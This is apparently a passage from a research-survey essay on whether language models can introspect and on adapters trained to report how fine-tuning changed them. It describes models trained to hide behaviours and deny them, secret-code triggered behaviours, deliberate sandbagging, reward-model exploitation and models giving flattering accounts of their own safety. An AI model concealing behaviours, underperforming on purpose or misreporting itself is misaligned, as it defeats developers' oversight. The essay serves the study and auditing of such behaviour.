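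Models consistently predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on capability, where a high score is good, so the gap isn't just a habit of giving low numbers. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. Still, a developer who asks a model whether it would lie under pressure should expect a flattering answer.

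These results are compatible with the experiments with Macbeth's condos, where the models' reports partly matched their choices even though general knowledge was no help. Each of those preferences applied to a single kind of choice, and the question named the attributes that mattered. *Strangers to Themselves* asked about tendencies that show up across many situations. A model may be able to describe a narrow, recently acquired preference but still describe its broader tendencies as if it were any other assistant.

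### Training a model on its own record

If a model lacks this knowledge, developers could try to teach it. *Strangers to Themselves* reports an attempt with four models. The researchers measured how often each model answered yes to various kinds of question and fine-tuned it to state those rates. They then asked each model to predict a measure of its own tendency to agree for 40 categories of question left out of the training.

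The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so the researchers measured each model's behaviour again and compared its predictions with both the old and new measurements.

| Model | Before training: match with its behaviour | After training: match with its new behaviour | After training: match with its old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
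| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted their behaviour better after training. But Qwen described its old behaviour better than its new one, so the training had partly taught it an outdated belief. Gemma hardly changed, and the same description fitted both versions.

*Strangers to Themselves* presents Llama as the model that partly describes its old behaviour, since its behaviour changed most. But in the published figures, Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. The figure for the new behaviour also comes from a smaller sample, which should have made it lower, so the two figures may have been swapped. As they stand, only Qwen's figures clearly support the claim.

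The training also improved the models' self-knowledge less than the table suggests. On a test of bias in decisions about people, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41. But predictions of Gemma's behavior based only on how other models behave also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. That leaves a gain of 0.29 in self-knowledge specific to Gemma. The corresponding gains for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14, and none of the four improved across the evaluations in general.

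The researchers also trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. *Strangers to Themselves* hypothesises that a model's next response is already taking shape in its internal activity when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that activity to the report. It also suggests that how often the model gives in to users depends on what it would do in many separate conversations, and may not be represented anywhere while it answers a question about itself.

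If that is right, asking "Which of these two reports would you write?" should work better than asking "Do you prefer thorough reports?" But the model's answer to the specific question might depend on its current preference even if its general description of itself is out of date.

### What an outsider could find out

Whether a model has looked inward also depends on what counts as looking inward. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the two. One of their examples concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and correctly judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. They count this as introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence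 and the sentence influenced the answer.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with the case of a sleeping patient. Someone takes her temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say correctly whether she has a fever, and a causal process links her temperature to her answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They therefore require *privileged access*, meaning that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could by any process that uses no more computation.

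They then repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for either a factual or a crazy sentence. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

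By this standard, the report-writing agent wasn't introspecting when it counted its short reports, since a user could have counted them too. Models may be worse than outsiders at using their own records. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models that saw how they had behaved in some situations predicted their own behaviour in others with a correlation of 0.19. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records.

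The reports on Macbeth's condos are harder to classify. As Singh and colleagues point out, an outsider can estimate the weights by watching the model choose, which is how the experimenters measured them. But watching also takes computation, and a single report gives all five weights. The reports would pass Song and colleagues' test only if an outsider needed more computation than the model did to describe the weights equally well.

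A model can also infer answers from its context when those answers are based on its internal activity. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the model's internal activity as it read them. After seeing examples, the model could often say which group a new sentence belonged to, which looked like knowledge of its own activity. But for groups based on the main pattern in that activity, a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always naming the larger group.

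There is also evidence for privileged access. Naphade and colleagues had models predict their own behaviour and each other's, for example which word would come fourth in a response or which option a model would choose in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). One of the four tasks, in which a model wrote clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of it had to guess the word, is less convincing because two copies may do well just by making the same associations. The tasks also concern particular responses, so models may still know little about their general tendencies.

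### Does the model have to represent its own state?

A model might predict its response by *self-simulation*, working out what it would say and then reporting the requested feature of that answer. Someone who saw only the prompt couldn't do this, so self-simulation can give the model privileged access. But Singh and colleagues argue that self-simulation isn't introspection in the strong sense, because the model needs to think only about the question, not about itself.

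They add a second condition, *second-order computation*, which requires the report to come from a representation of one of the model's other representations. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France only has to represent France and its capital. To report, for the right reason, that this answer was a guess, it would have to represent how it reached the answer.

Accurate reports can't show that a model meets this condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity exceeds a certain level. The rule might detect interference reliably, and its output would depend on the network's actual state, but it wouldn't have to represent that state as the network's own. They offer no direct test of the condition, and think that settling whether a model meets it will require evidence about how models work internally.

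The condition is also stricter than what some accounts require for people to know what they want. If Marta imagines the two evenings to find out whether she prefers a dinner, she doesn't have to represent her own state of mind until she answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge such accounts and criticize only the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect themselves.

### Noticing interference

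In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model notices that someone has interfered with it, which is closer to the altered agent's situation. Lindsey recorded the *activations* (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of Anthropic's Claude models when they were about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The result, a *concept vector*, roughly represents what is specific to that word.

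Lindsey then told the models that researchers could inject thoughts into them, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he added the vector for one of 50 words to the model's activations while it responded. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that had already written "ocean" could have inferred the injection from its own text.

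Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models in the study, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. The models Anthropic had released to the public reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

In most trials, however, the model failed. After an injection of "ocean", one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection changed what the model wrote but not its answer about whether anyone had interfered, much as the developer changed which reports the agent wrote but not its belief.

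Lindsey had also warned the models, which makes the injection a partially observed modification. In a test closer to a private modification, he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" An injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as its own. So its answer depended on its earlier internal activity, and Lindsey could make the answer false by changing that activity. Like the people in the choice-blindness experiments, the model accepted something it hadn't chosen.

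Morris and Plunkett at first thought that detecting an injection avoided causal bypassing. A vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with injections, so it seemed able to make a model report one only through the state it created. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, since an injection of "bread" could make the model mention bread directly. A commenter on their post objected that the vector might also make the model more inclined to bring up the concept later in its response, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" would let it do so.

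Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. The model could then mention the injected concept without saying it had detected one, but Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials. The reader accepted this as decent evidence but thought a subtler kind of bypassing might still be happening.

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that the models may only have noticed that *something* was unusual. They gave open models a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often tell an injection from an ordinary trial, as the Claude models could, but both also often described the strange prompt as an injection. When the researchers let them answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered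 that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, argues for a similar conclusion, that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often guess a common word instead. Detecting an anomaly without identifying it could still be useful to a developer, provided that unusual prompts didn't cause too many false alarms.

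But it probably wouldn't detect retraining. An injection temporarily changes a model's activations but not its weights, so the rest of the network works as before and the injected activity can stand out. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes what is normal for the model. Once a preference for short reports is part of how the model ordinarily works, there may be nothing unusual to detect.

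The contrast isn't always this sharp. Bozoukov and colleagues added one fixed vector to a model's activations, which amounts to a permanent injection, and reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning it to take risks. A model altered this way might notice something odd. Conversely, a model that fails to notice injections can still describe a retrained preference correctly, since it can know what it prefers without noticing that anyone has changed it.

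### Which kind of introspection does a developer need?

Comşa and Shanahan defend their weaker notion by arguing that it doesn't depend on disputed ideas such as immediate knowledge of one's own mind. Some accounts of human introspection also give privileged access a smaller role, and Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that people often explain themselves by inference. It would be odd to deny that a model introspects because it lacks privileged access, which people may lack too. Lindsey likewise claims only a *functional* awareness, and leaves open whether it has the philosophical significance of human introspection.

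A developer who has changed a model's preference mainly needs the model's answer to change with it. The weaker notion requires a causal link between the two, but that isn't enough if other things easily override the link, as the request for a crazy sentence did in the temperature experiment. The developer needs a grounded report whose link to the preference holds across the situations where the model will be used. Morris and Plunkett argue that a learned self-description may fail in unfamiliar situations because training can't supply one for every context. Tang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar text support this argument.

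Privileged access matters less when the developer can observe the model's choices. A developer who can easily test 50 choices doesn't need to ask the model about them. But when a situation is too rare or dangerous to stage, a self-report about what the model would do is valuable only if it contains information the developer couldn't have worked out from earlier tests.

A developer can find out what a model prefers now without the model doing any second-order computation. A fuel gauge is useful because it tracks the level in the tank, whether or not it represents anything. But to report, without being told, that its preference has *changed*, the model also needs a record of its earlier preference to compare with the new one. Without that record, even a model with perfect access to its present preference would answer "short" without knowing that it used to answer "thorough".

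## Can models be trained to report how they were changed?

Researchers can make up for a model's missing record of its earlier preferences by training an adapter (a small set of added weights) on many altered copies of one original model. Because every copy comes from the same original, the adapter can learn what is normal for that model and describe how each copy differs. Plunkett and colleagues also trained models on accurate reports, but those models learned to describe their own choices, whereas this separate adapter learns to describe changes in copies it was not trained on.

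### Training on copies with known changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning, because it interprets the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It has three steps:

1. Make many copies of a model and fine-tune each one in a known way, so that a correct description of the change is available.
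2. Attach the same adapter to each copy, ask what has changed, and train the adapter to make the correct description more likely. The copy's own weights stay fixed.
3. Attach the adapter to copies it did not train on, and ask them too.

Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the change that fine-tuning made to copy i, and A the adapter. If q is a question and yᵢ the correct answer for copy i, training adjusts A to minimise

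L(A) = −average of log P(yᵢ | q, M + Δᵢ + A)

over all copies and questions. The loss is low when every copy, with the adapter attached, gives its own correct description a high probability. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use the same objective.

In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, each copy learned to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. Otherwise it behaved like the original. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with different topics. A language model scored each answer from 1 (hardly related to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

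| How the researchers looked for the topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the copy directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Guessing from 20 answers, with the secret code before each question | 4.73 |
| Asking the copy with the adapter attached | 4.76 |

Without the adapter, 85 of the 100 copies scored 1. With it, none did, and 87 scored 5. The adapter did as well as an observer who knew the code, although nobody had given the copy the code. When Goel and colleagues let GPT-5.1 question both the copy and the original, it rarely found the topic, even with 100 queries. The adapter needed many examples, however. Its average score was 2.32 with 36 training copies and 4.17 with 291.

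Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and more varied changes. They built 682 copies in eight categories. Some copies mentioned tidal pools in any context, for example, and others downplayed fire risks. They trained adapters on different combinations of categories, then had each adapter describe some copies they had held back. To stop the adapters from inventing behaviours, they trained each one further to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

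The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as covertly promoting a country's interests, that had also been trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so a developer using it would still have to find out which guess was right.

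### When the change is of an unfamiliar kind

Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on copies that had learned news stories about a single event. It had to state the headline behind the stories, and it scored 4.22 on new copies of Qwen3-4B. But on the other kind of copy, each adapter did little better than asking without an adapter. The news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines.

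More varied training helps models report changes, but mostly changes of familiar kinds. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of training categories from one to seven on Qwen3-14B, the rate of correct reports of new behaviours from those categories rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.0 per cent with five categories and then levelled off.

Whether a model can report a change also depends on how the developer made it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a released introspection adapter on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies. They sampled five responses to each of 100 questions, and at least one of the five was always correct. When they produced the same behaviour with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter gave a correct response to only 10 of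 the questions. None of its responses were correct for a model that switched entirely to French, and at least 99 per cent of them confidently described some other behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters often make models, especially the original model, report behaviours from the training set that they don't have, which makes the reports harder to interpret. They tested two models that others had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. With the adapter attached, these models claimed to sandbag in 33.0 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other hidden behaviours. Many of the sandbagging models' claims mentioned a password that would restore correct answers, a detail from the adapter's training set.

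Suppose a user thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model sandbags, and the model then reports that it does. By Bayes' theorem, the chance rises to 0.3 × 0.33 / (0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.158), or about 47 per cent. This report is more informative than the privately altered agent's answer, which left the user's estimate at 30 per cent, but it is only a reason to investigate further. The rates are uncertain because they come from two sandbagging models, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of the same kind for comparison.

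The choice of training copies can also affect what an adapter tends to report. When Shenoy and colleagues included copies that played harmless expert roles, the average rate of correct reports about the AuditBench models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that training on so many harmless copies made the adapter less likely to report harm.

For the report-writing agent, an adapter trained on changes of topic might name a topic and not mention length. An adapter trained on changes of style would be more likely to mention length, but even an answer graded as correct might not tell the developer whether the agent prefers thorough reports or short ones. Shenoy and colleagues' grading instructions, for example, accept "I have issues with response length" as a correct report from a model that writes very long responses.

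### Changes nobody intended

In these experiments, the researchers chose each change before making it. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations may unknowingly make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such side effects. They had to measure the correct answers, since nobody had written them down in advance.

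The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and a language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They labelled a fine-tuned version riskier in a category if its average rating was at least 0.08 above the original's, safer if it was at least 0.08 below, and unchanged otherwise.

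They also designed a new adapter, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter. In the models they used, the output of an altered layer is the sum of two parts: what the original weights produce (the base output) and what fine-tuning adds (the difference). The two kinds of adapter use these parts differently:

- **Ordinary adapter:** layer output = base + difference + adapter(layer input)
- **Delta-aware adapter:** layer output = base + adapter(base, difference)

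The ordinary adapter in a layer receives only the layer's input, so it can't separately process what fine-tuning adds to the layer's output. The delta-aware adapter receives two inputs, the base output and the change fine-tuning makes to it. It rescales each one and passes them through separate weights before combining them.

Yoshida and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter on nine categories and kept four for testing: financial harm, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers ("safer", "unchanged" or "riskier") each method gave for fine-tuned models not used in training.

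| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the most common training label | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
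| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The models' unaided answers about their own safety were less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The delta-aware adapter did best in every column, while the ordinary adapter beat a constant answer in only one. For Gemma in new categories, however, the delta-aware adapter beat a constant answer by less than a percentage point. It also did worse there than the ordinary adapter on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight (26.3 against 36.7), which suggests that it relied heavily on the most common label.

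The classifier had the highest average score on new categories in models that had been used in training. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that such scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage for adapters, and note that Singh and colleagues had also found simple classifiers competitive. But an adapter can also describe a change in prose. When asked for full reports, both kinds of adapter gave better ones than the unaided models in every test, and the delta-aware adapter gave the best.

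### Starting from a model's own training data

Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new adapter for each model they examine, rather than relying on changes made to other models. They need the developer's fine-tuning data, but not a description of what the model learned from it.

They first record the model's activations as it reads prompts from that data and as it reads ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two is a direction that should represent the behaviour the model learned. They then ask general questions, such as whether the model responds unusually in any way, and train the adapter to keep the model's activations close to that direction while it answers. They suspect that without this, the model falls back on stock claims about being helpful and harmless. The objective also encourages the model to describe the behaviour instead of carrying it out, for example to say that it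 switches to French instead of answering in French.

They compared this method with the released introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. Their adapters gave at least one correct report in five attempts for 66 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent for the introspection adapter. Of all responses, 29 per cent described a wrong behaviour with their adapters, compared with 59 per cent with the introspection adapter.

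Because this method uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might describe the data and not the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by training adapters for five stages of the model that learned to switch to French, using the same data for all five. The adapters succeeded on at most 8 per cent of questions at the two stages before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and on more than 50 per cent at the later stages. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on the data.

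They also looked for reports that went beyond the training data. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions but, under certain instructions, also gave false answers to other questions. A language model judged that 420 of 500 reports described this general tendency. But independent raters agreed with only about 30 per cent of a sample of such judgements from across the experiments, so the true number is probably much lower.

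### What the reports leave out

An adapter can identify a new behaviour without revealing when it occurs. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but the adapters failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to recognise a code without being able to produce it, as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that reports that correctly identified a behaviour often included invented conditions, such as that the model switches to French when a user greets it in Spanish.

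Self-reports can also miss the goal behind a set of behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a system that scores responses during training. The model reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter attached, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores. A developer might learn that the report-writing agent now writes short reports, but not whether it prefers them or is trying to please users who are in a hurry.

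Adapters are also less likely to report behaviours the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues took two models with hidden behaviours and used each as the original when training a new adapter. The adapters reported the behaviours in 8 and 10 per cent of responses, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the behaviours were added afterwards. Much of the original's behaviour seems to become the adapter's baseline, so a developer who wants to find a change needs an original from before the change.

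### The model's knowledge or an instrument's reading

An adapter works on the changed weights, so its answer, unlike the privately altered agent's, can depend on what the developer did.

Yoshida and colleagues tested this dependence directly. They paired models that fine-tuning had made safer with models it had made riskier in the same category. While one model was answering, they replaced the difference in one of its layers with the other model's. This tended to move the answer towards the other model's when they used the delta-aware adapter, but the effect was weaker with the ordinary adapter and sometimes went in the opposite direction. So the delta-aware adapter's reports depend partly on the difference itself.

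It is less clear whose knowledge such a report expresses. Goel and colleagues point out that their method has two equally good descriptions, because the order of addition doesn't matter:

(M + Δ) + A = (M + A) + Δ

There are two ways to view the combination of model, change and adapter. In one, the altered model receives an adapter that lets it describe itself. In the other, the original model and the adapter form an interpreter, which then receives the change and describes it. The weights and answers are the same either way, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether the model knows itself or an instrument is reading it.

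Shenoy and colleagues suggest that their adapters draw out an ability the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed set of numbers to the activity of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The numbers were the same for every copy of the model, so they held no information about how a particular copy had been changed. That information must have come from the copy itself, in a form it could put into words with little help.

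But a model can contain information about its preference without believing what the information implies. If the developer learns the report-writing agent's actual preference and then removes the adapter, the agent will again say that it prefers thorough reports, because its own belief is still outdated. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

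The delta-aware adapter looks even more like an instrument. It uses the difference as information but doesn't add it to the layer's output the way the fine-tuned model does. So while the system produces the report, it may not behave like the fine-tuned model or have the preference it describes. "I became riskier" would then be a first-person statement about another model. Goel and colleagues mention a related risk, that their own adapter may interfere with the change it is supposed to interpret.

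Whether the result shows privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. Someone who could only talk to Goel and colleagues' copies rarely found the hidden topic, but someone with the weights can train their own classifier or adapter. The adapter's value to a developer, who has the weights, depends on whether it is more accurate or more efficient than other ways of examining them.

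Yoshida and colleagues propose using self-reports as an easy first check before a full safety evaluation. Developers can use them this way without settling whether the model knows itself, but they do need to test the adapter. It should detect known changes of the relevant kind, made with the same fine-tuning method, and detect none in an unchanged model.
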